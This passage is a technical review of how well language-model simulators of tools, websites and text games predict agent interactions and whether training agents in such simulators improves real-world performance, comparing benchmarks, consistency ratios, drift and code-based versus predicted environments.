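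The company's earlier research measured success differently. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, Deshpande (2026) argued for models that fill in a response in any order instead of from left to right, reasoning that the fields of a response constrain one another. For example, a delivery date near the end may determine a fee near the beginning. These models beat larger conventional ones on several tests, but the main comparison was based on how closely the generated text resembled recorded responses. A simulated booking record can score well on that measure and still have the wrong number of free rooms, which GlobeBench would count as a failure.

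## Do simulations stay accurate over many steps?

AgentWorldBench, EnvSimBench and GlobeBench all give the simulator a true history or a true state before every prediction. In ordinary use, a simulator gets a true history or state only at the start, and then predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

Deshpande found that once a simulated tool had returned an error, the simulator tended to keep returning errors. In one case, every retry of a navigation command timed out, although the command should have worked the first time.

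### Five text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues measured both single steps and whole rollouts. For simulators, they used general-purpose models prompted with instructions and either zero or three examples, and small models fine-tuned on recordings of the real environment. The table shows how often the simulator's next observation exactly matched the real one.

| Environment | What the agent does | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
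|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores, such as cooling a mug | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | Simple experiments, such as measuring a melting point | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | Text adventures with keys, doors and rooms | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | Searching for a product and buying it | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | Single calls to online tools | 0% | 48.9% |

A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored within 2 points of Qwen in every environment. The prompted models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

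In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cabinets, so it had to track changes but never had to guess what was inside them. But in StableToolBench, many answers depend on facts that are not in the prompt. When asked for the codes of Japanese banks, the simulator made up banks with codes such as "01234567".

The environments also needed different amounts of training data. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 recorded runs in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, and at about 70,000 in WebShop. In StableToolBench, it was still improving at 160,000 examples.

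### Replaying simulated actions in the real environment

To test whole rollouts, Li and colleagues let an agent attempt a task inside the simulator, choosing each action in response to simulated output. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment and checked whether the task succeeded there. The *consistency ratio* compares this with how well the agent does when it works in the real environment from the start:

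consistency ratio = success rate of replayed actions / success rate in the real environment

GPT-4o, for example, completed 29.36% of its shopping tasks on the real WebShop site. When it shopped in the simulator and the researchers replayed its actions on the real site, 16.51% succeeded. The ratio is 16.51 / 29.36, or 0.56, so GPT-4o succeeded a little over half as often when it worked from simulated pages.

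Seven agents were tested in four environments. StableToolBench has no rollouts because each task is a single call. The success rates below are averages over the agents, with the fine-tuned Qwen model as the simulator.

| Environment | Real success | Replayed success | Consistency ratio | Ratio with Llama as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
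| TextWorld | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The Qwen simulator matched the real output of a single step more often in WebShop (79%) than in TextWorld (71%), but its multi-step rollouts were much more reliable in TextWorld. Many of the TextWorld mismatches are probably harmless differences in wording. In WebShop, a wrong search page can make the rest of the rollout wrong, because the agent may click on a product that the real page doesn't list.

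The rollout tests used only the fine-tuned simulators, so they give no evidence that a prompted model would stay consistent for a whole task. Even the best prompted model got 23% of single steps wrong in ALFWorld.

### Starting from real observations

Li and colleagues recovered most of the loss on WebShop by starting the simulation from real search results, which raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

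This works because the search page contains almost all the information that the simulator can't deduce. The simulator can't work out which pyjamas this particular shop sells from general knowledge of shops. The fine-tuned model has memorised some of the catalogue, and in one published example its first two results had the same product codes as the real ones. Once the agent has picked a product that exists, the remaining steps are mostly choosing a size and colour and clicking "buy", which work the same way for every product.

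The result is encouraging for anyone who can query part of the real system easily and safely. For example, a hotel could look up its actual free rooms and simulate only the booking. The result is less useful when the real system is unavailable. Li and colleagues also report the improvement for only one agent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a more general version, in which the system periodically returns to observed evidence during a long prediction.

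### When a different agent uses the simulator

All the training recordings for the rollout tests came from GPT-4o. Other agents may take different actions, and the simulator may have seen few examples of the results. GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 0.70 in SciWorld, 0.71 in TextWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues say this is because weaker agents take actions that don't serve the task and so end up in situations the training data doesn't cover.

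An agent's weakness can't fully explain these failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash won every real TextWorld game, but only 76% of its replayed runs succeeded. Replay success probably depends on how much an agent's behaviour differs from GPT-4o's, and even a capable agent can differ a lot.

Li and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would help by training two simulators of SciWorld on 4,000 runs each. The first learned only from GPT-4o's runs, and the second learned from 1,000 runs by each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, had a ratio of 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second.

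That is a large improvement in the ratio but a small one in games won. GPT-4o-mini's replayed success rate rose from 6.15% to 10.26%, or about eight more games in 200. For the four agents whose runs were in neither training set, Li and colleagues report that the mean of the four separate ratios rose from 0.83 to 0.91. Dividing the average success rates instead, as in the main results above, gives 0.90 and 0.91, almost no change. Gemini's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Varied training data probably helps with unusual agents, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

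Changing the rooms mattered less than changing the agent. In ALFWorld, the Qwen simulator had a ratio of 0.94 on familiar room types with new layouts and 0.96 on tasks with unfamiliar rooms or layouts. The ratios may have stayed high partly because the simulator received a description of each new home.

Over time, an agent in training can also explore states that the simulator never learned about, until the simulated responses stop resembling those of any real environment. Li and colleagues call this *hallucination drift* in their later survey.

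### What the consistency ratio misses

The consistency ratio doesn't account for the simulator's own report of whether the agent succeeded, which is what someone relying on the simulator sees. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo had a near-perfect ratio of 0.99, but the simulator reported success in 50% of its runs and only 37% succeeded on replay. The gap was wider for GPT-4o-mini in TextWorld, where the simulator reported a win in every game and the replayed actions won 69% of them.

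The survey misdescribes this ratio as the share of simulated successes that also succeed in reality. For GPT-4o in WebShop, the simulator reported success in 17.43% of runs, so that share would be the replayed success rate divided by 17.43%, which is 0.95, while the ratio is 0.56. The simulator was usually right when it reported a purchase, but GPT-4o made far fewer correct purchases using the simulator than using the real site.

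The ratio also compares totals rather than individual tasks. If an agent solves one half of the games in reality and its replayed actions solve only the other half, the ratio is a perfect 1. Huang and colleagues use a stricter version that compares results task by task. They also compare simulated and real runs step by step to check whether the agent chooses the same actions in both.

The ratio can exceed 1. GPT-4.1 scored 1.07 in SciWorld because its replayed actions succeeded in 46.3% of games, compared with 43.4% when it played the real version. A simulator may sometimes steer an agent towards better actions, but a difference of 3 points could easily be chance in a test set of 200 games.

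Replaying a fixed list of actions is a harsh test because the agent can't react to surprises, whereas a live agent that found a product missing could choose another. The test is also lenient, since a simulator can get any number of details wrong without affecting the ratio, as long as the task still succeeds. The ratio is therefore a better guide to whether simulated runs are useful training examples than to whether the simulated record is correct.

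These environments are small. A TextWorld game has a handful of rooms and about ten objects, and the recorded runs stop after at most 50 turns. The results don't show what would happen in a large business system over several hundred turns.

### How fast accuracy falls

A single ratio for each environment doesn't show when a simulation goes wrong. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends tracking a relevant score as the number of steps grows, and several studies from 2026 do this.

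*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether simulations stay accurate over many steps. Later steps in a task may be harder to predict, which would look like drift, so each model had to predict the same observation from different distances. At a distance of ten steps, the model gets the true history up to ten steps before that observation, followed by the ten actions the agent actually took.

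They compared three ways of predicting the result of a series of actions. A *recursive* model predicts one observation at a time and takes its own earlier predictions as input, like an ordinary simulator. A *direct* model takes all the actions as input and predicts only the final observation. Their own method writes a summary of the state and then lists the changes that each action causes, all in one pass. A program applies the changes to the summary, and the model never uses the result to predict more changes.

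The scores below measure how well the facts in the predicted text match the real ones in ScienceWorld, the environment that Li and colleagues call SciWorld.

| Method | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 94.5 | 84.7 | 73.7 |
| Direct | 97.0 | 91.2 | 79.6 |
| List of changes | 96.4 | 92.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 82.1 | 79.2 | 68.2 |

The recursive model lost 21 points over ten steps, so a good single-step score can be a poor guide to accuracy over a long run. But the direct model, which never takes its own predictions as input, also lost 17 points. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from going so long without a real observation, and feeding errors back makes the decline somewhat worse.

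High scores at one step can also be easier to get than they look. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on CEO-Bench, a simulated company in which the models predicted figures such as cash and subscriber numbers. At one step, the recursive model scored 92.5, but repeating the last known figures scored 90.1. At ten steps, the scores had fallen to 70.3 and 59.2 respectively.

In Jericho, a collection of text adventures, the best method depended on the number of steps. The recursive model was the most accurate at one step, where its estimate of the player's score was off by 0.2 points on average, compared with 1.3 for the list of changes. At 20 steps, the recursive model was off by 4.7 points and the list of changes by 2.2. A developer who chose between them based on single-step accuracy would pick the less accurate one for a long simulation.

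### What happens to a planted error

Wang and colleagues also inserted a false fact into the state summary in CEO-Bench, saying that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. They compared their method with a recursive model that works from the same kind of summary. With the false fact, the recursive model lost 8 points at one step, 12 at ten, and 8 to 14 at every distance in between. The error neither faded nor grew out of control. A false fact irrelevant to the scored figures had almost no effect.

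The model that lists changes lost only 3 points at one step and almost none at ten. Wang and colleagues say the difference between the models is partly because this one doesn't read its own predictions. That can't explain the gap at one step, when neither model has an earlier prediction to read. Their additional training probably explains some of that gap, since a version with less training lost 6 points at one step.

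The method also takes a list of actions in advance, which suits an agent comparing plans. But an agent using a simulator as its environment chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last one. The simulator could rerun all the actions so far from the original state at every turn, but its new answer might contradict its earlier ones. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method helps agents in interactive use.

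### Drift in longer interactive runs

There is less evidence from longer runs. *PatchWorld* (2026) fed a prompted model its own predictions for five steps in seven environments, and the average word overlap with the real output fell only from 0.64 to 0.59. But five steps is short, and word overlap can stay high when a single number is wrong.

During agent training in Deshpande's study, programs checked whether each simulated response agreed with the state. A conventional language model's pass rate fell from 96.1% in the first five turns to 89.4% after turn 25. For a model that can fill in the parts of a response in any order, the pass rate fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. In both cases, the failure rate rose to more than two and a half times its early level. The later turns come only from runs that lasted that long, and those runs may have been harder from the start.

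In one run, the simulator let the agent pick up the same thermometer at turns 6, 15 and 17, although the agent was already holding it. In another, the second page of a list of songs repeated the first, so the agent counted the songs twice.

An LLM judge was more favorable in an earlier check of 50 runs longer than 25 turns, rating the two kinds of model 4.7 and 4.6 out of 5 for coherence. Judges may miss a repeated page or a duplicate thermometer because each response looks normal by itself.

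In Deshpande's AppWorld simulations, an ordinary program checked whether each call was valid, selected the matching records and handled any call that created or deleted something. The language model mostly had to format the selected records. A simulator that had to keep track of the records itself would probably drift faster.

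## When should the model write the simulator instead of being it?

Deshpande's mix of program and model is one way to divide the work. Developers can also leave all the work to the model, have a program keep the record while the model decides what changes, or have the model write a program once and then run that program.

Suppose an agent books room 101 for Okafor under each design. In the first, the model reads the transcript and writes "Booking confirmed". In the second, the model reads a record that lists two free rooms, then submits a reply and three changes for a program to save. In the third, a booking function that a model wrote earlier checks that the room is free and makes the same three changes, without using a language model.

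| | Model predicts everything | Model predicts, program keeps the record | Model writes code once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where errors enter | At any step, in working out the state or applying a rule | In the reply or the changes the model submits | In the code, when the model writes it |
| Do they repeat? | They vary from run to run | They vary, but a wrong entry stays in the record | The same mistake occurs whenever the faulty line runs |
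| Cost of a step | One model call | One or more model calls | Almost nothing |
| Poorly suited to | Long runs with exact counts | Facts that have no place in the record | Rules nobody can state, and actions nobody foresaw |

A mistake that repeats is easier to find and only has to be fixed once. But until someone finds it, it affects every booking of that kind, and an agent in training can learn to depend on it. Errors in a model's predictions are not purely random either. In EnvSimBench, for example, models often left out new log entries.

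Code also can't handle a request that nobody planned for. If an agent asks to swap two guests' rooms and there is no function for that, the program returns an error, while a model can work out a sensible swap. That helps only if the real booking system allows swaps. If it doesn't, the error was correct and the model has simulated a feature that the real system lacks.

Li and colleagues begin their survey with the same division, between simulators in which the model carries out the transition and those in which its code does. They recommend code when the target's rules are fixed and can be written down, as with games and software tools, and prediction when the target depends on broad knowledge of the world. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives search engines as an example of a target that is impractical to code. Li and colleagues called combinations of the two approaches underexplored in June 2026, and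 the two systems described next followed in October.

### Trace2Env: prediction with a record

Trace2Env is the system from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on AgentWorldBench with a session record and notes. It is meant for cases where nobody can run the original software but recordings of past sessions survive. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the recordings, pairs each action with its result, and notes what seems to have changed. If it can't tell which action caused a change, it leaves the change out.
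2. It compiles a reference file called a *worldbook*. This lists the possible actions and the things that can change, keeps the original exchanges, and adds general rules with links to the recordings that support them. The model compares the rules with any counterexamples and marks the doubtful ones.
3. When an agent acts in the simulation, a second model consults the worldbook, the current record and the session so far. A program flags past exchanges that are useful only for their format, so that a guest from an old recording doesn't turn up in the new session.
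4. The model proposes a reply and a list of changes.
5. A program tries the changes on a copy of the record. It checks that each field exists, is allowed to change and has the right type, and that the result breaks no known constraint. If the changes pass, it saves them.

These checks would stop a model from setting the number of free rooms to "several", but they could easily accept 2 when the right number is 1. In its standard setting, Trace2Env discards rejected changes but still sends the reply, so an agent could read "Booking confirmed" while the record shows the room as free. A stricter setting reports a failure instead.

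In single-step tests in seven environments, Trace2Env raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average judge score from 69.51 with direct prompting to 75.94, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 68.71 to 75.75. The difference was larger over whole tasks, where the researchers replayed the agent's actions in the real environment.

| | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, direct prompting | 97% | 3% |
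| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, direct prompting | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

In the real environments, the agent succeeded on 93% of ALFWorld tasks and 85% of SciWorld tasks, so the consistency ratio rose from 0.03 to 0.91 in ALFWorld and from 0.53 to 0.71 in SciWorld. The SciWorld test had only 40 tasks, so the improvement there amounts to six tasks.

One ALFWorld task shows how direct prompting failed. The agent had to place two tissue boxes on a coffee table and typed "put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1". The real game doesn't accept that command and replies "Nothing happens." The directly prompted model reported that the box was on the table, and everything after that was consistent with this false placement. Trace2Env replied "Nothing happens," as the real game does. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for help, found that the right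 verb was "move", and finished the task with actions that also worked in the real game.

This example depends as much on knowing the game's commands as on remembering its state. Similarly, in the researchers' own breakdown for terminals, removing the state record lowered the score by only 0.97 points (standard error 0.78), so the true effect could be zero. That test supplies the full, true history at every step, so a record can add little. The researchers don't report the same comparison for whole tasks, where a record should matter most. The evidence that recordings help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that keeping a state record helps.

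The full system is also expensive. For terminals, it makes about five model calls and costs $0.187 per prediction, compared with about $0.04 for direct prompting. A version that looks up a fixed set of material and then predicts in a single call kept about 80% of the improvement for $0.054.

### TESS: one function per type of action

*TESS* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) plans household tasks using code written by a language model. Its main test environment, VirtualHome, represents an apartment as a graph of objects and the relations between them, such as a mug being on a table. It has hundreds of kinds of object but only about 40 types of action, and opening a fridge has much the same effect as opening a cabinet. The model therefore writes two short Python functions for each type of action. One checks whether the action is possible, and the other updates the graph with the result.

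In the hotel, one pair of functions would cover booking any room for any guest. If the second function didn't lower the free-room count, the same error would occur for every room.

TESS then uses the functions to search for a plan. A language model turns the user's request into conditions that a program can check, such as "the mug is in the cabinet", and guides the agent around the apartment until it has seen the objects it needs. A search program tries sequences of actions on the simulated graph until all the conditions hold. The language model rules out pointless actions but never predicts a transition. Writing the functions took about 2,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output for the whole experiment.

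With GPT-4.1 models, TESS completed 85.1% of familiar VirtualHome tasks, compared with 75.5% for the best other method using the same models. It completed 71.4% of tasks with unfamiliar objects, compared with 47.8%, and 74.7% of tasks of an unfamiliar type, compared with 75.0%. The methods with these best competing results could see the whole apartment from the start, but TESS could not. In ALFWorld, TESS completed 96.4% of tasks in familiar rooms and 98.5% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 93.6% and 91.8% for the best alternative.

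These figures measure the whole system, including the search and the exploration, so they don't show how accurate the functions are. When Xu and colleagues supplied the correct goal conditions, TESS still failed 18% of VirtualHome tasks, and they don't say how many of those failures came from a wrong function. TESS also needs a known list of actions, and can't handle random results or an environment that changes by itself, such as a hotel where other guests are booking at the same time.

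### Comparing code with prediction

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of accuracy in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the written rules of three small simulated worlds: a software project, a shared orchard and a hospital queue. The model either wrote a program from the rules or used the rules to predict each new state itself. The programs got every step right in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while direct prediction made at least one mistake in every run. On average, the first mistake came after one or two steps in the software project and the hospital queue, and after about 11 in the orchard.

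In the software project, the program ran at 14,997 steps per second, while direct prediction ran at 0.32. Qwen2.5-7B, which made the predictions, is small and old. A current model, or one fine-tuned on recordings, would predict far better. But Qwen2.5-7B also wrote all the programs, so writing the rules as code was easier for it than applying them 20 times in a row. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software they used to build the worlds.

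*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs for training agents. GPT-5 wrote 1,000 environments, each with a database. They averaged about 2,000 lines of code and cost about 57 cents each. The researchers trained agents of three sizes in 526 of these environments. For comparison, they trained agents on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 predicting every response. The table shows average scores across the three sizes on tests of calling functions (BFCLv3), customer service (τ²-bench) and using real online tools (MCP-Universe).

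| | GPT-5 predicts | Code, judge sees database changes | Code, judge sees only the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| τ²-bench | 25.5 | 31.7 | 24.4 |
| MCP-Universe | 7.6 | 10.1 | 9.3 |

The agents trained in code did better at every size on every test. Wang and colleagues suggest that code gives agents a more stable environment to learn from. But in the last column, where the LLM judge deciding whether each attempt had succeeded couldn't see what had changed in the database, most of code's advantage disappeared. GPT-5's simulation has no real database to inspect, so a judge would have had to rely on the transcript there too. Code may therefore have helped in this experiment mainly by making success easier to check, and less by giving better responses.

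This was a test of utility rather than fidelity, because the environments were invented and had no real target to match.

### Code can be reliably wrong

Two LLM judges examined 100 of the environments in *Agent World Model* and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. They estimated that the bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible. The most common type, at 44% of the bugs, was failing to handle an unusual input. GPT-5 had up to five attempts to repair each piece of code that failed to run, but this step missed bugs that don't stop the code from running, such as a booking function that doesn't lower the room count.

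Schwoebel and colleagues call their programs "verified", meaning that each one ran without breaking a set of declared conditions, such as a count never falling below zero. When they used a 3-billion-parameter model to write the code, every program passed these checks, but none had all the rules right.

Comparing a program's output with recordings of the real system is a better check, but it can miss rare rules. If a rule comes up in a proportion r of sessions, the chance that N randomly chosen sessions never show it is

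Pr(rule never appears) = (1 − r)ᴺ

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested this with a small game resembling chess. After 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided about 2.5% of games between players who moved at random, so a sample of 40 such games has a 36% chance of including no game decided by it. But the rule decided about half of the games between competent players, who are harder to beat quickly.

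GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a version of the rules that left out one rule. Nine of them matched every recorded move they were tested on. A planning program that used these nine to choose its moves scored 34.5% against an opponent with the correct rules, where an equal player would score about 50%. The models did not work out the missing rule even when given more examples of it. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed the test, and the planning program scored 47.1% using them.

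The choice of test games can matter more than their number. In another game, Aguilar Martín deliberately wrote a faulty function for working out hidden information. The function passed a check on 2,000 random games, yet an agent that relied on it lost every real game. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game played by a competent player exposed the fault. For a hotel simulator, this means testing the code on sessions a capable agent would produce, including attempts to book the last room, and having someone who knows the hotel's rules read the code.

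Code is also much less dependable when nobody can supply the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues had models write programs for the software project from recordings alone. The best got 43% of the test cases right, compared with 100% from written rules, and a model with 30 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. The recordings came from random actions, which rarely led to the situations that would have revealed one of the rules. Likewise, a model could not learn a hotel's overbooking policy from recordings in which the hotel was never full.

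Trace2Env's results are partly similar. Adding only general rules to its lists of actions and fields didn't improve its terminal score, but adding the original exchanges raised it by about 2.5 points. If only recordings are available, it seems better to let the model consult them during the simulation than to rely entirely on the rules it extracts from them.

### Choosing a design

Code is the best choice when someone can state the rules, list the possible actions and check the result. Its advantage grows with longer runs and repeated use, since writing the simulator takes much more work than running it. If the real software's code is available and safe to run, there is little reason to have a model imitate it.

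Prediction with a record suits a system whose rules are only partly known but whose important facts fit into a list of fields, especially if recordings are available to consult. The developer needs the budget for extra calls and should compare the record with the real system's state wherever possible, because a program can check an entry's format much more easily than whether the entry is true.

Direct prediction is enough for short simulations, for a first trial of an idea, and for targets such as a search engine or a conversation, where the main difficulty is producing varied content. Keeping a record of the pages it invents would still help a simulated search engine return the same page when it is requested again.

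A hotel simulator could reasonably combine code and a model. Code should handle rooms, prices and cancellations, while the model could answer a guest who asks for a quiet room with a view. The model should have to call the booking function before it promises anything, or it could confirm a room that the code never reserved.

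## Does training in a simulated environment improve an agent in the real one?

The direct way to test whether a simulator is useful for training is to train an agent in it and then measure the agent's performance on the real target. For example, an agent could practise on a simulated booking system and then take bookings at the real hotel. Comparing the agent with an untrained copy shows whether the practice helped at all. Comparing it with a copy trained on the real system shows whether the simulator can replace that system for training, and comparing it with a copy trained in another simulator shows which simulator is better for practice. Few studies make all three comparisons.

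### Simia: practice without the real software

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, which trains agents in two ways without running the software they will use. In one, a large model (GPT-5 or o4-mini) writes complete practice runs for a smaller model to copy. Its prompt contains one example run, the available tools, the rules the agent must follow and the required format. The large model writes each new run in a single pass, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A program then repairs broken formatting and discards runs that use nonexistent tools, but it can't check whether the tool results are right.

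The researchers turned about 5,000 existing runs of airline and shop customer service into 90,000 simulated ones. Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% on τ²-bench without training, 35.7% after training to copy the existing runs and 49.3% after training to copy the simulated ones. The larger number of simulated runs explains part of this difference, but when the researchers trained another small model on equal numbers of each kind, the simulated runs still did better on τ²-bench and about as well on two other benchmarks. However, GPT-5 and o4-mini also wrote the agent's side of the simulated runs, so the small models were copying the decisions of much stronger agents. The simulated runs were clearly good training data, but these results are little evidence of how accurate the simulated tools were.

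Simia's other method tests the simulation better because the agent makes its own decisions and learns by reinforcement learning. o4-mini simulates the environment turn by turn and judges at the end whether the agent succeeded. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, had already been trained to imitate simulated runs. It then practised on simulated office tasks that use one app, and the researchers tested it in the real OfficeBench software on tasks that use two or three.

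| Training | Two apps | Three apps |
|---|---|---|
| Copying simulated runs only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then practice in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then practice in the simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Training in the simulation produced better results than training in the real software, though the difference may be very small. Most of the paper's OfficeBench percentages are consistent with a test of 51 two-app tasks and 55 three-app tasks. If those were the counts, the simulation led by two tasks in one group and about three in the other.

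The researchers attribute the lead to better error messages. The real software returns a short, fixed message when an action fails. In one example, o4-mini instead explained that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan. This is a fidelity error, because the real software never gives such explanations. The agent was also getting hints from a much stronger model. It did not get these hints in the final test, so it must have learned something that works without them.

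On τ²-bench, the same kind of practice added only 2 or 3 points, and the researchers did not compare it with practice in the real environment.

### DreamGym: simulation first, reality later

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that training "does not require perfectly realistic environments", only experience that is varied, informative and causally sensible. The simulator in their system, DreamGym, is a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on recordings of the real environment. It looks up similar recorded steps, reasons about the agent's action, and predicts whether the task is complete and what the next page contains, written as a clean list instead of the underlying code. DreamGym also writes new tasks based on ones that the agent completes only some of the time, because the agent learns the most from these.

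The table averages the real success rates of three small agents, each trained with two reinforcement learning methods.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Simulation only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Simulation, then 5,000 real steps | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Training only in simulation worked almost as well as real training on WebShop but scored nearly 6 points lower on ALFWorld. Adding a short period of real practice made up the difference, using a sixteenth as many real steps as real training alone. On WebArena, a set of realistic websites, simulation did better than real training, which barely worked because the sites are slow and hard to reset. The paper reports DreamGym's success rate on WebArena as above 30% in the text but 9–15% in a table.

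The "simulation only" result still depended on real data, because the simulator learned from real recordings. The agent also practised on tasks that DreamGym generated. When Chen and colleagues removed those tasks, a WebArena score of 13.3% fell to 7.3%, about what real training achieved. Removing the simulator's reasoning lowered the score by the same amount. The choice of practice tasks therefore mattered about as much as the quality of the predictions, and someone could in principle improve the tasks in a real environment too.

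### Qwen-AgentWorld: the instructions made the difference

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team used its simulator to train agents in several settings and tested all of them in real environments. The team built 4,000 simulated environments from a small number of recordings of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles tasks such as email and scheduling. The simulator itself had not been trained on OpenClaw. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in these environments twice, once with the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model as the simulator and once with the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus.

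| Simulator used in training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Training in the purpose-built simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, helped the agent, while training in the general one barely did. Qwen-AgentWorld also scores about 8 points higher on AgentWorldBench, so the more accurate simulator was the more useful one, though this comparison covers only one pair of simulators.

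For tool use, training agents in the same simulator gave very different results depending on the simulator's prompt. Some agents trained with a simulator that had detailed instructions, and others trained with the same simulator without them. Both groups were then tested on Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, and MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks with many steps.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
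|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Plain simulation | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulation with detailed instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The instructions specified how the simulator should respond at each turn and what final state would count as success. They also added obstacles, such as occasional errors, results split over several pages, and batches in which some operations fail. For the hotel, the instructions might specify that the first booking request times out and that the simulator lists free rooms five at a time.

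The team thinks plain simulation failed because the simulator had too little information about the environment to respond faithfully. That is plausible, but the instructions both gave the simulator more information, which should make it more accurate, and made the environment harder than the real one usually is. The experiment can't separate these two effects. It also had no agent trained on the real tools, so it doesn't show that simulation was better than real practice.

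### Why an invented web beat a real search engine

The Qwen Team compared training in simulation with training on real web search. It invented 1,000 worlds, each based on a table of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. The agent searched for answers while Qwen-AgentWorld wrote the search results and web pages. The team made up the facts so that the agent would have to search instead of answering from memory, and so that it wouldn't mistake what it read for facts about the real world.

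The test was WideSearch, in which agents fill in tables using the real web. Its main score, F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries it found. The agent scored 34.0 before and 50.3 after training in the invented worlds. An agent trained with a live search engine scored 45.6.

The simulator could not have been more accurate than the live search engine, because accuracy here means matching a real search engine. Search is also Qwen-AgentWorld's lowest-scoring domain on AgentWorldBench.

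The difference probably arose because the simulator was instructed to write search snippets that hinted at an answer without giving it, so the agent had to open the full page. Over training, that agent went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4. Real snippets often contained enough to answer the practice questions, and the agent trained on them went from 2.5 pages to 1.5. The test involved filling in large tables, which takes details that snippets usually leave out, so the habit of opening pages helped.

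The two agents must also have practised on different questions, because a live search engine can't find facts about invented worlds. A fairer comparison would train both agents on the same real questions and shorten the live engine's snippets. If the agent trained with the live engine also learned to open pages and reached 50, the improvement would be due to the shortened snippets.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that WideSearch scores are fairly easy to raise. The team trained the same starting model only to predict what environments would return, with no searching or other tool use. Its score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, slightly above that of the agent that had practised with a live search engine. The model also improved on six other benchmarks. The team found that it often predicted the result of an action before taking it, and that these predictions became more accurate. On terminal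 tasks, the share that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

### Accuracy and usefulness can come apart

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues compared simulated and real practice runs more evenly than Simia did. They had the same small agent collect 1,000 successful runs in the real environment and 1,000 in the simulator, then trained copies of another small model on each set. The two sets worked equally well in SciWorld, and the simulated runs were competitive with the real ones in WebShop. Training on both sets gave the best result in SciWorld, but that model had twice as much data.

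This is surprising for WebShop, where actions chosen in the simulator had worked only about two-thirds as often as actions chosen on the real site. The simulator also labelled its own runs as successes or failures, so some of the 1,000 "successes" probably would have failed on the real site. The likely explanation is that a model copying these runs learns how to search, compare products and choose a size. It can learn these skills even if the products aren't real. Similarly, the simulator from *Qwen-AgentWorld* ranked 15th of 20 on GlobeBench, but training in it still produced better agents.

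Grimm and colleagues' idea of value equivalence explains why errors like these are harmless, but not why Simia's overly helpful error messages and the withheld search answers seem to have helped by changing what the agent experienced. Teachers do something similar when they set exercises that are harder than the job, or explain a mistake that a customer would only complain about.

An accurate simulator can also fail to provide useful training. If a simulator perfectly reproduced a quiet week at the hotel, an agent trained in it would never have dealt with a full hotel. The live search engine is the extreme case, because it was perfectly accurate but provided less useful training. Plain simulation also failed to improve the Tool Decathlon score, even though it used the same model that ranked first on AgentWorldBench.

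Fidelity still matters. The unrealistic features that helped were those that rewarded a habit the real task also rewards. If the real hotel accepts only one date format and the simulator accepts any, practice in the simulator will not teach the agent to use the right one.

### Checking a purchase before making it

A simulator can also help an agent that is already working in the real environment. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so a wrong purchase can't be undone. Li and colleagues had agents simulate each purchase first, then buy if the simulator predicted success and keep shopping if it didn't. They varied how many times an agent could check.

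| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
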